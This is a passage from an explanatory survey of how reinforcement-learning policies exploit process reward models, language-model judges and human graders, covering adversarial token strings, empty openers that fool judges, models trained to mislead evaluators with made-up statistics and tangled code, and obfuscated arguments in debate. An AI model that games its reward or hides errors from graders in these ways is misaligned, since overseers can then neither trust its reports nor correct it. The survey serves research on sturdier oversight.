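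For the first test, they built PRM-BiasBench by having GPT-4o edit ProcessBench solutions or questions in eight ways. GPT-4o also checked the edits, and people reviewed those that changed a score by more than 0.5. The table gives the average change in score for the two 7-billion-parameter PRMs.

| Edit | Qwen PRM | Skywork PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make it wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
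| Make it terser | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reorder text within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Swap in an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Insert a false assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

The first four edits preserve the meaning and barely change the scores. The next three should lower the scores sharply, but they do so unevenly. The Skywork PRM estimates the chance of a right answer, which makes its weak response to a false assumption partly understandable. In the published example, the edit adds "Assuming that a and b are both greater than 20" to a step. If the rest of the solution never uses that assumption, the chance of a right answer hardly changes.

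Tiwari and colleagues report conflicting results for the swapped question. They write in the main text that Skywork reliably detects the swap, with score changes clustered around −0.8, while Qwen mostly misses it. But in their summary table, Qwen's score drops more than Skywork's. The table gives Skywork a mean change of −0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.25, so at most 15% of its changes could be −0.8 or lower. The table lists the same two figures for Skywork when the question is removed, so it may contain a copying error. As published, the test doesn't establish which PRM is better at detecting that a solution answers a different question.

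Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current PRMs are "fluency detectors rather than reasoning verifiers". That seems too strong for the Qwen PRM, which ignored changes of style and reacted sharply to altered numbers and false assumptions. But its average for false assumptions hides how uneven the scores were. The PRM cut many to zero and left others almost unchanged, so a policy trained against it could still earn reward with the errors it barely penalizes.

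In the second test, a string of 100 optimised tokens raised the smallest PRM's average score on eight unseen flawed solutions from 0.305 to 0.924. The larger Skywork PRM went only from 0.320 to 0.377, and the Qwen PRM fell from 0.287 to 0.245. These results clearly show that the smallest PRM is exploitable, but they are weaker evidence that the other two are safe, because a different search might find a string that works on them.

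### Training on the score alone

The third test used ordinary training without a deliberate attack. Tiwari and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on problems from AIME 2024, with a PRM's score as the only reward. With the smaller Skywork PRM, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3–4%. With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy answered every problem with the same sentence: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

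To find out what had raised the Skywork score, they had the trained policy's solutions to AIME 2025 problems rephrased without changing the mathematics. The untrained policy averaged 0.246 on these problems and the trained one 0.641. After rephrasing, the trained policy's solutions averaged 0.472. The share of the gain that depended on wording is therefore

$$\frac{0.641 - 0.472}{0.641 - 0.246} = \frac{0.169}{0.395} \approx 43\%.$$

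The other 57% of the gain isn't necessarily from better reasoning, since a habit of writing more steps or adding impressive but irrelevant formulas would also survive rephrasing. The score is supposed to estimate the chance of success, so even 0.472 would be far too high if the policy solved as few of these problems as it did of the training ones. The 43% therefore measures reliance on wording, and much more of the gain could have come without better reasoning. Rephrasing the untrained policy's solutions as well would have shown how much rephrasing by itself lowers scores. The first test suggests that this effect is small, since rephrasing lowered the larger Skywork PRM's scores by only 0.02.

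The flat accuracy is less informative than the PRMs' increasing rewards for failed attempts. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so 3–4% is about one problem. A 1.5-billion-parameter model solves so few that it would have learned little even with a perfect answer check. If the problems were easier, solving them might be the simplest way for a policy to raise its score.

In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) trained two policies on easier problems, from GSM8K and MATH. The reward was either an answer check or the product of the Qwen PRM's step scores.

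| Policy | Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | answer check | 71.1% | 39.8% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | PRM alone | 31.2% | 14.2% |
| 7 billion parameters | answer check | 92.3% | 61.7% |
| 7 billion parameters | PRM alone | 92.0% | 61.0% |

The small policy's collapse shows that this failure doesn't require impossible problems. The larger policy was almost unaffected, possibly because it already solved most of the training problems and could easily score well with correct solutions. It is also possible that neither reward changed it much. The damage seen in the 1.5-billion-parameter policy may therefore not occur in larger ones, and only a few PRMs have been tested this way.

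Agrawal and colleagues also used a second PRM, Math-Shepherd's, to score the responses of a policy trained on the Qwen PRM's scores. The responses averaged 0.51 from the Qwen PRM and 0.03 from Math-Shepherd's, and only 1.7% of the answers were right. A gap this large is a useful warning sign because it suggests that the policy has learned the quirks of one PRM. But a higher score from the second PRM doesn't prove that the reasoning is better. Math-Shepherd's PRM gave 0.14 to a policy trained with both a PRM and an answer check, and only 1.6% of that policy's answers were right.

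### Labels that depend on who continues the solution

One source of these faults is the training data. Many PRMs learn from hard labels, which mark a step as correct if at least one sampled continuation reaches the right answer. Suppose a step is invalid, but the model completing the solution notices or bypasses the error in 20% of its attempts. With eight attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.8^8 = 83\%$, so the step will usually count as correct. If a step is valid but the problem is so hard that the model succeeds in only 5% of its attempts, the chance of at least one success in eight is $1 - 0.95^8 = 34\%$, so the step will usually count as wrong.

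If a step is labeled correct when enough sampled continuations reach the right answer, sampling more continuations marks fewer correct steps as wrong but more wrong steps as correct. Requiring more successes does the reverse. Zhang and colleagues tried thresholds from one success in eight to seven in eight, and results got worse as the threshold rose. *SCAN* (2025) attributes the noise in the labels mainly to the limits of the model that writes the continuations. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) argues that whether a step is correct shouldn't depend on which model continues the solution.

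The ProcessBench results fit this account. On its competition-level problems, the PRM trained on Zhang and colleagues' continuation labels accepted only 41% to 54% of fully correct solutions. The PRM trained on human labels accepted 86% to 87%, although those labels covered only MATH problems. Training on Math-Shepherd's data caused the opposite fault, producing a PRM that accepted about 95% of the correct solutions on the hardest problems but located only 4% of the errors.

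Better labels help a great deal. Zhang and colleagues had a 72-billion-parameter language model check each step, and kept a solution only if the model's judgment and the labels derived from continuations placed the first error at the same step. This kept about 40% of the data, and a PRM trained on it did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on the model's labels for the full set. Their final 7-billion-parameter PRM, trained on a larger set filtered in the same way, reached an F1 of 73.5, compared with 56.5 from human labels. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* instead uses the PRM's own confidence to correct doubtful labels during training, which raised average F1 by up to 27 points over training on the noisy labels.

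### Right about the step, wrong about the solution

Cleaner labels don't solve every problem. The PRM with the F1 of 73.5 is the one that gave full reward to "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." In a sense its score was correct, because that sentence contains no error. As in Cheng and colleagues' runs, the PRM couldn't detect that no more steps would follow. Detecting errors more accurately wouldn't prevent this exploit. That requires checking that the response answers the question.

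Judging steps in order also makes it easy to miss an error that a look back from the end would reveal. Lightman and colleagues published a solution to a problem about two dog walkers that fooled their PRM. The solution correctly set up the equation

$$\frac{16+4x}{12} = \frac{16+x}{12-x}.$$

Later it moved a term to the left-hand side but also kept it on the right, which led to $x = 2$ instead of $x = 5$. Every step after that error follows from the one before. Substituting 2 into the original equation gives 2 on the left and 1.8 on the right, so checking the final answer would have exposed the mistake. A person might well do that check, but the PRM only scores whether each new line looks correct given the earlier ones.

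Agrawal and colleagues found that PRM scores are also less reliable on harder problems. The Qwen PRM's scores matched answer correctness reasonably well on MATH-500, but many correct solutions received low scores on two harder sets. This is a drawback for training because step scores are most useful on problems that the policy rarely solves.

### Does the PRM read the question?

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) measured how much a reward model's score changed when they removed the question, parts of the solution, or everything except the final answer. Removing the question generally changed the score least, and removing all the steps changed it most.

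In one experiment, a small Skywork PRM chose among solutions nearly as well when it wasn't given the question. A 7-billion-parameter maths model averaged 64.4% on four benchmarks with a single attempt. When the PRM chose among 16 attempts, the average rose to 66.5% with the question and 66.1% without it.

Xu and colleagues infer that reward models assess coherence more than true reasoning quality. Their results support this only in part. A solution often repeats the facts it needs, so hiding the question may remove little information. For example, the sound marble response still contains 16/64. The scores also changed a lot when Xu and colleagues altered the numbers in the question, so the PRM did compare the question with the solution when it had both. The scores should change, because a solution to the original problem is usually wrong for the altered one.

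A consistent response can still fail to answer the question. Suppose a policy answers the marble question with "The other marbles make up 48/64 of the jar, which is 3/4." The arithmetic is correct and the text is coherent, but the question asks for a different fraction. Only a grader that compares the response with the question can reject it.

### Adjusting the features behind a high score

If a PRM overrates reasoning because of recognisable features of the text, it may be possible to find those features inside the model and reduce their influence. Song, Song and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Causal Reward Adjustment*. In one of their examples, the PRM gave a score of 0.973 to a step that requires $5 \le x \le -5$, which no number satisfies.

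They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of two PRMs. A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-expresses a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large set. They then labelled wrong steps with high scores as hacking and looked for features that were much more or less active on those steps than on all others. If $Z$ is the activity of such a feature, the corrected score of a step $x$ is

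$$\hat{R}(x) = \sum_z \mathrm{PRM}(x, Z = z)\, P(Z = z).$$

The method sets the feature to each of its typical values, scores the step with the PRM each time, and averages the scores, weighting each by how common that value is. Suppose a PRM scores a wrong step 0.90 with the feature active and 0.50 without it, and the feature is active in 30% of all steps. The corrected score is 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.7 × 0.50 = 0.62, whether or not the step has the feature.

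Song and colleagues used the corrected scores in a beam search over reasoning steps. Accuracy rose from 57.3% to 60.2% on MATH and from 77.9% to 79.5% on GSM8K, averaged over three policies and two PRMs. Adjusting randomly chosen features had almost no effect on the scores, so the choice of features evidently mattered.

It is less certain that the features represent style. Song and colleagues compared wrong, high-scoring steps with all other steps, so a feature could stand out because it marks a difficult topic or an actual mathematical error. Comparing wrong steps with right steps that scored equally high would have better isolated the features that mislead the PRM.

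The correction is also small compared with the scoring errors that training can exploit. It lowered the scores of hacking steps by about 0.04 on average. If a PRM overrates a kind of invalid reasoning by 0.1, a correction of that size leaves an error of 0.06. By the tilting formula with $\beta = 0.02$, optimisation would still multiply the frequency of that reasoning, relative to valid reasoning, by $e^3 \approx 20$. Song and colleagues did not train a policy on the corrected scores. Such a policy could also learn to exploit features that were rare in the text they analysed, much as penalising length led to overconfidence in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment.

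### PRMs that write a critique first

A PRM can also write a critique before scoring. This lets it redo a calculation or substitute a result back into an equation, which would have caught the dog walkers' $x = 2$. Zhang and colleagues' ProcessBench results offer some support. OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model they prompted to find the first error, reached an F1 of 87.9, compared with 78.3 for their largest PRM. GPT-4o reached only 61.9, so writing a critique isn't enough by itself.

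A critique can be wrong or irrelevant even when the final verdict is right, so some researchers train the critique as well. *EnGRICH* (2026) derives criteria from human critiques and uses them to reward each part of a model's critique. It reports improvements on seven reward-model benchmarks and in policies trained with the resulting model. The main obstacle, described in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, is that good human critiques are scarce and expensive, while imperfect substitutes weaken the reward model and make its training less stable.

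No 2026 study appears to have tested a critique-writing PRM on edits like those in PRM-BiasBench and then trained a policy on its score alone. Rahman and colleagues' earlier PRM wrote out its checks and still gave full reward for solutions to unrelated problems. Higher benchmark scores can't rule out a similar fault in newer models, since the Qwen PRM scored highest among open PRMs on ProcessBench and still gave its maximum score to an empty sentence.

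## Are language-model judges and human graders harder to fool?

Language-model judges have also rewarded responses that contained no answer, even when the judge was given the correct one. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) discovered this when a training run collapsed, as they describe in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. The judge saw the question, the response and a reference answer, and had to reply "yes" if the response's final answer matched the reference and "no" otherwise. During training, responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. When the trained model was tested on 5,000 other questions, 94% of its responses were just "Thought Process:", and the judge passed about 90% of all the responses.

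Ordinary responses often begin with such phrases, so the policy already produced them. It only had to learn to stop after them, which probably made the exploit easy to find.

A rule-based checker would have rejected these responses because they contain no answer. Developers use judges anyway because rules often fail to recognise a right answer written in an unexpected form. On VerifyBench, a benchmark for graders that have a reference answer, a popular rule-based checker was right 67% of the time and GPT-4o 94%.

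### Ten responses with no answer in them

Zhao and colleagues then tested a range of judges on ten such responses. Four were a blank space or a single punctuation mark, and the other six were openers, including "Solution" in four languages. The table shows how often judges wrongly accepted them on five benchmarks.

| Judge | Average, all ten responses | "Thought process:", lowest and highest benchmark | Highest rate for any response |
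|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 73–91% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 67–91% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 2–29% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 4–24% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 1–34% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier (trained as a judge) | 9.7% | 17–87% | 87.0% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 1–34% | 37.3% |

According to the paper's text, punctuation such as a colon misled GPT-4o up to 35% of the time. The rates in its detailed results are 24% for a colon and 36% for a blank space, both on GSM8K. These judges date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, so the rates may not apply to current models.

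Whether a policy learns such an exploit depends on how much reward it could earn without it. If a judge accepts "Solution" on 40% of questions and the policy can answer 60% of questions correctly, answering "Solution" to every question would lower its reward. But if the judge always gives the same verdict on the same input, it will accept "Solution" on the same questions every time. A policy that can recognise those questions can answer "Solution" to the ones it can't solve and still be rewarded.

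### Why some large judges did worse

Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters accepted fewer empty responses than those with 32 and 72 billion. Zhao and colleagues suspect that a large judge solves the question itself, then compares the reference with its own answer instead of the policy's. If so, hiding the question should lower the false acceptance rate. On maths, Qwen2.5-72B's average rate fell from 88% to zero on GSM8K and from 79% to 3% on MATH. It fell only from 62% to 50% on NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions, so the explanation is incomplete. It also doesn't explain why Llama 3 8B, with an average false acceptance rate of 77%, was almost as easy to fool as Llama 3 70B, while Qwen2.5-7B averaged 13%.

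Having judges reason first and vote did not reliably make them harder to fool. Zhao and colleagues asked four open models to reason before deciding and took the majority of five verdicts. This lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average rate of accepting empty responses from 67% to 51% but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 13% to 40%. On GSM8K, the smaller model's rate rose from 13% to 88%. Because the experiment changed the prompt and added voting at the same time, we can't tell which caused the increases. Voting alone would amplify the judge's existing tendency. If a judge accepts an empty response 40% of the time, a majority of five independent verdicts accepts it 32% of the time, but a rate of 60% becomes 68%.

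### Repairing the judge

To fix this, Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 questions from an existing set of 160,000 judging examples and had GPT-4o mini write a solution to each. They kept only the first sentence of each solution, such as "To solve the problem, we need to find the mode, median, and average", and labelled it as incorrect. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B on the old and new examples together. The resulting judge accepted the ten responses 0.1% of the time on average and never more than 2.9% of the time, though none of the ten appeared in its training examples. On 500 ordinary responses, it agreed with people about as well as GPT-4o did.

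Most of the drop from 12.6% to 0.1% came from ordinary training for the task rather than from the new examples. An earlier judge, trained from the same base model on only the 160,000 old examples, averaged 1.1%. The new examples mainly helped with the worst cases, where the rate fell from 11.5% to 2.9%.

The repair also covers only one kind of exploit. Zhao and colleagues suggest that phrases from the end of a solution, such as a claim to have checked the work, might fool judges too. Because this judge compares only final answers, it would still pass a correct answer reached by unsound reasoning, as in the example of the struck-out sixes.

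### Persuading people

A human grader would presumably reject an answer that is only a colon. People are more easily fooled by a wrong answer with a persuasive argument, as Wen, Zhong and colleagues found in two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024).

In the first task, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The evaluators were 35 native English speakers recruited online, many of them teachers, writers or editors. They could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second task, another 7-billion-parameter model wrote Python programs. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program, and could write tests and run the code. Evaluators in both tasks earned more for correct verdicts.

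The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, either with a reward model built from human judgements of such arguments or with a general one built from public votes in Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. For programming, they gave a reward of 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests for the problem. They did this to imitate the evaluators, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

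| Training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' true accuracy barely changed. After the first kind of training, evaluators choosing between two answers were wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

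The trained models learned to make errors harder to spot. On the reading task, the original model sometimes contradicted itself or invented irrelevant evidence, while the trained one kept its argument consistent and made up convincing statistics. On the programming task, the trained model wrote more tangled code, with fewer separate functions. Evaluators who couldn't follow the code relied on a few tests of their own, and some wrong programs passed all of those tests.

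Wen and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. Evaluators did not put less effort into judging the trained models' output, and 71% to 90% of them, depending on the setting, made more errors on it. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the model's wrong answers misled people far less often. Most of the damage therefore came from the faulty rewards rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

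The programming task is weaker evidence than the general preference task. Its reward was weak by design, and a policy rewarded for passing two easy tests will naturally write programs that pass easy tests. With only ten evaluators, the increase in their errors was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). The general preference data is more realistic because developers do train on preference votes.

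Evaluators also had only three minutes to judge passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take roughly a quarter of an hour to read, so they had to search for relevant lines or trust the argument. The experiment shows that training can exploit people who can't check everything, but it doesn't show how often an expert with enough time would be fooled. Wen and colleagues list the time limit and the lack of variation in evaluators' ability among the study's limitations.

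### Proofs, where the grader has to read

In the reading task, evaluators could have found the answer in the passage. A proof has no short answer to compare with a key, so its grader has to judge the reasoning itself. A solution with flawed reasoning can then no longer earn reward just by reaching the correct answer, but the reward depends entirely on the grader's judgment.

In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested how well models trained largely on final answers could write proofs. They gave eleven reasoning models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), with four attempts at each. Human graders with olympiad experience, four in all and two per problem, marked the proofs out of 7 points each, for a total of 42. The best model, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points, or 30%. Seven of the eleven scored below 5%, although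 such models were already matching top human competitors in contests that grade only the final answer.

The models almost always claimed to have solved the problem. Some of their errors looked like effects of training on final answers. They generalised from a few small cases, which often works when only the answer counts. They also put final answers in a box when the problem didn't ask for one. On one problem, a model correctly found that every even number satisfies the conditions, then boxed 2. Petrov and colleagues attribute the boxing to this training, which is plausible, although they didn't compare models trained with and without it.

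These scores are now out of date. *MathArena* (2025), a benchmark built on new competitions, still reported scores below 40% on the proofs of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). But Intelligibberish's *GPT-5.4 Scores 95% on USAMO 2026* (2026), a secondary account of *MathArena*'s next USAMO evaluation, reports that GPT-5.4 scored 95.24%, or 40 of 42 points. In July 2026, Huawei and the Chinese company Xiaohongshu announced perfect scores at the IMO, according to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026). Seven of the 666 human contestants also had perfect scores.

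Research mathematics is still harder. The best model solved six or seven of the ten research-level problems in the second round of the First Proof test, according to *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, June 2026).

The IMO's organisers graded the 2026 solutions from Huawei and Xiaohongshu. An investor also reported perfect scores for four other models, but *Premieră mondială* (2026), an article in the Romanian newspaper Jurnalul, says that agents based on Claude graded those. The four models' solutions may well be right, but grading by these agents is weaker evidence of that than grading by the organisers.

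### When the judge has the marking scheme

Petrov and colleagues also had three models grade the 2025 USAMO solutions. Each received the marking scheme, a verified solution and an example of good grading. The table gives average scores out of 42, calculated from the results for individual models.

| Grader | Four best models | Other seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 10.0 | 1.5 |
| o4-mini | 13.7 | 7.0 |
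| Claude 3.7 | 19.9 | 16.2 |
| o3-mini | 19.9 | 18.1 |

These judges scored solutions too high and also understated the differences between them, which training relies on. The experts scored the two groups 8.5 points apart, while o3-mini scored them less than 2 points apart. o3-mini gave its highest score, 23.8, to QwQ, an open model that the experts scored at 1.2. Training against such a judge could easily reward solutions like QwQ's, which Petrov and colleagues suggest were simpler and easier for the judge to interpret.

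o4-mini, the judge that agreed most closely with the experts, had another bias. On average, it scored solutions from the four OpenAI models more than 8 points higher than the experts did, and those from the other seven models less than 3 points higher. It may have given higher scores to text like its own, or simply to clear presentation, since the human graders also found some of the OpenAI solutions better organised.

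A marking scheme can also give points to unsound solutions. On the first USAMO problem, a solution earned 1 of the 7 points for writing a formula for each digit of a number, before doing any of the difficult work. If every attempt in a GRPO group fails, those that earn this point still get a positive advantage. That may help the policy learn to start the problem, but it can also teach it to earn the opening points and then bluff. A scheme that awards points for checking conditions could reward the sentence "all the conditions hold" if the judge doesn't verify it.

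The rubric reward model for Miracle Steps gave full marks to some flawed solutions, and other judges overlooked deleted computations. A policy could learn to write solutions with these defects, but neither result shows that any policy has done so.

### Training a verifier for proofs

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) tried to build a judge good enough for its scores to be used to train a model. Most parts of their system block a particular way of earning reward without doing the work.

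The first part is a verifier, a language model that reads a proof without a reference solution, lists its faults and gives it a score. A complete and rigorous proof scores 1, a sound one with minor errors or omissions 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one 0. Mathematicians scored a set of proofs to provide training data. If $s$ is the expert's score and $s'$ the verifier's, the verifier earns

$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|,$$

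provided its report follows the required format. With only three levels, there are fewer easy points to collect than in a seven-point scheme.

However, this reward checks only the score. Suppose a proof wrongly assumes that a triangle is equilateral. The verifier could miss this, report a nonexistent arithmetic error in another line, and score the proof 0. Because that score is right, the verifier would earn full reward, just as a flawed-correct solution does when only its final answer is checked.

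The second part, the meta-verifier, closes this gap. It checks whether the faults in the verifier's report exist and whether they justify the score. Mathematicians rated a set of reports to train it, and its rating $R_{\text{meta}}$ then multiplies the verifier's reward:

$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}.$$

A report that gives a proof the right score for invented reasons now earns no reward if the meta-verifier rates the report 0. The average rating of reports on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed as accurate as before. But the same meta-verifier supplied both the reward and these ratings, so part of the rise could come from reports that pleased it without being better, and ratings by mathematicians would have been a better test.

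The third part is the generator, which writes the proofs. Shao and colleagues found that a generator asked to assess its own proof tends to call it correct, even when the verifier easily finds faults. They therefore trained it to write a proof followed by a self-assessment in the verifier's format. If both are in the right format, the reward is

$$R = 0.76\, s + 0.24\, (1 - |s' - s|)\, R_{\text{meta}},$$

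where $s$ is now the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the generator's own score, and $R_{\text{meta}}$ rates the self-assessment. The next table assumes that this rating is always 1.

| Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

If the verifier catches an error, the generator earns more reward for admitting it than for hiding it, and the most for fixing it before finishing.

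In the same table, if the verifier misses a flaw and scores the proof 1, a generator that admits the flaw earns 0.76, while one that conceals it can earn 1. The reward therefore trains the generator to agree with the verifier, which rewards honesty only when the verifier is right.

The generator also has a small incentive to submit a proof with an obvious error and admit it. Suppose it has a 10% chance of proving a hard theorem but can't tell whether an attempt has succeeded. If it always claims success, it earns 0.10 on average. If it submits a proof with one obvious error and reports that error accurately, it earns 0.24. Nothing in the results suggests that the generator learned to do this, and the incentive disappears if the generator can tell its good proofs from its bad ones.

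### Keeping the verifier ahead

A fixed verifier becomes easier to exploit as the generator improves, so Shao and colleagues kept retraining it on new proofs. At first, experts labelled these proofs with help from the verifier's reports. Later, the researchers automated the labelling:

1. The verifier analyses each proof many times.
2. For every analysis that reports a fault, the meta-verifier checks several times whether the fault is real, and the majority decides.
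3. If enough confirmed analyses agree on the lowest score, the proof gets that score as its label.
4. If no analysis finds a real fault, the proof gets a label of 1. Unclear cases go to experts or out of the dataset.

This procedure replaced all human labelling in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with experts' judgements, though they give no figure.

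Repeated checks are good at catching faults that the verifier sometimes detects. If each analysis has a 10% chance of finding a fault, 64 independent analyses all miss it about once in 850 cases. If the chance is 1%, they all miss it 53% of the time. If the verifier never detects that kind of fault, more checks don't help, and the procedure labels the flawed proof as correct. The next verifier then learns to approve such proofs, so automatic labelling could reinforce a weakness left by the initial expert labels.

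The contest results suggest that any such blind spots were not large on olympiad problems. In the setting that used the most compute, the system started with 64 proofs of each problem, analysed each proof 64 times, and revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds. Mathematicians then graded the highest-scoring proofs. The system fully solved five of the six problems from IMO 2025, four of six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, and eleven of twelve from the 2024 Putnam, a North American undergraduate contest. It scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam, where the best human scored 90.

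The proofs for all the fully solved problems passed all 64 checks. On most of the others, the generator identified real faults in its own work. This is much better evidence than the system's lead over GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 easier problems, because the system's own verifier graded those. But 24 contest problems are too few to rule out rare kinds of undetected error, and olympiad proofs are short compared with research papers.

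### Faults that nobody can find

These methods all assume that someone who looks hard enough can find the fault in a bad argument. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano questioned this in 2020 while studying debate, a method in which two models argue opposite sides and a human judge decides between them. Debate was supposed to save the judge from checking a long argument, because the opponent would point to its weakest step. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could prevent this with what they called an obfuscated argument. It has many plausible steps, at least one of which is false, and neither debater knows which.

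For example, suppose a 600-digit number is the product of two large primes. A debater claims it is prime, divides the possible smaller factors into a million ranges, and states that each range contains no factor. Only one of the million statements is false. A quick test shows the number isn't prime, so the opponent knows the argument fails somewhere. But finding the false statement means factoring the number, which no known method can do in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer.

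In this example, the judge could run the quick test too, but most arguments have no such shortcut. Without one, the opponent can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest opponent could just as easily say that about a valid proof. Checking steps at random won't help much either. If one of 1,000 steps is false, checking 20 finds it 2% of the time.

A proof that passes 64 checks could have the same problem. Passing means that the verifier found no fault, which would also be true of an obfuscated argument. Training may not produce such arguments, because a policy would have to write long chains with well-hidden errors, and experts could locate most of the errors in the contest proofs. But any grader that approves arguments when it can't find a fault gives the policy an incentive to hide errors.

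The most developed reply is a version of debate that Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed in 2025. One model, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true and doesn't have to find a false one. The prover can then challenge a probability it considers wrong, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. If neither model can tell which step is false, the prover can't pick out a challenge that would help it. In the example, the estimator can give each range a one-in-a-million chance of containing a factor. Each statement is then almost certainly true, but the small doubts add up, so the argument as a whole doesn't establish that the number is prime.

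Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, an honest debater can win without much more computation than its opponent. The most important is stability, which means the conclusion must not depend on very small changes in the steps' probabilities. Many valid arguments fail this condition. If a proof has 1,000 necessary steps and the estimator is 99.9% sure of each, independently of the rest, its confidence in the whole proof is only about 37%, even if every step is true. The protocol would reject that proof along with obfuscated arguments, unless the prover could make each step more certain or support the conclusion in another way. Machine-checked proofs avoid this problem because a program verifies every step, but they work only for claims that someone can state in a formal language.

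## Can outcome and process rewards cover each other's gaps?

An answer checker gives full reward to the solution with the struck-out sixes, and a PRM can give full reward to a sentence that solves nothing. Because the two kinds of grader fail on different responses, many developers have tried to combine them. How well this works depends largely on which grader's score takes priority when the two differ.

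### The safety case for supervising steps

Some of the interest in supervising reasoning comes from concern about safety. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (Stuhlmüller and Byun, 2022) explains why the authors' research organisation, Ought, preferred it. A developer can either break a task into parts that people understand, and supervise the reasoning in each, or optimise a whole system for its final results. Stuhlmüller and Byun argue that supervising the reasoning makes language models useful where no one can check the outcome in time, as in long-range forecasting, policy decisions and theoretical research. In the long run, they expect it to prevent catastrophes caused by systems that game the measure of their results.

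OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) claimed a similar benefit for PRMs, because step rewards directly train a model to produce reasoning that people endorse. But Stuhlmüller and Byun proposed that people design the parts of the task, whereas in PRM training the policy decides how to divide its own reasoning and a learned model scores the steps in place of people. The policy can then game those scores, as it did when it split simple sums into many small steps. Human supervision is also limited, and it might do more good if developers used it to specify the outcome better.

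*Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* (Byrnes, 2023) examines a version of process-based supervision from Holden Karnofsky, who got the idea mainly from Paul Christiano. The system can't affect the outside world while it is thinking. People then review what it proposes, and training rewards the system for their approval, never for the later results. Byrnes thinks this removes one way training could reward dangerous behaviour, but he doesn't consider it a complete solution to safety because the system could still acquire goals that nobody intended. He also expects the system to be less capable, because it will find it hard to outdo the people who approve its plans if it never learns from the results.

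Researchers now also call this idea MONA, for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Training rewards each step only for the approval that step receives, but the person approving it considers where it might lead. Most PRM training also credits a step with the scores of later steps, so an opening such as "Let us treat each digit separately" earns credit for all the easy steps that follow. Under MONA, a grader would have to approve the opening itself.

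### Why DeepSeek-R1 checked only answers

In January 2025, DeepSeek reported that it had trained R1-Zero with rewards from rules that checked the answer and its format. It said it used no learned reward model because one may be hacked in large-scale training, and because retraining one takes computing power and complicates the process. DeepSeek had also tried process reward models and listed them among its unsuccessful attempts. It had trouble defining a step in general reasoning and judging whether an intermediate step was right.

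DeepSeek seems to rely on rules where it has an answer key and on learned graders where it doesn't. It used reward models in a later stage of training the full R1 model, on general requests, which have no answer key. The helpfulness model was given only the final summary to score, while the harmlessness model was also given the reasoning. For DeepSeekMath-V2, the company trained a verifier to score proofs and used its scores as a reward.

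Other companies publish less about their training. Li, Wang and colleagues say in *Step-GRPO* that commercial developers make limited use of PRMs in reinforcement learning because of reward hacking and the cost of step-level supervision. Academic researchers are still looking for ways to combine outcome and process rewards, usually with small models.

### Do final results contain enough information?

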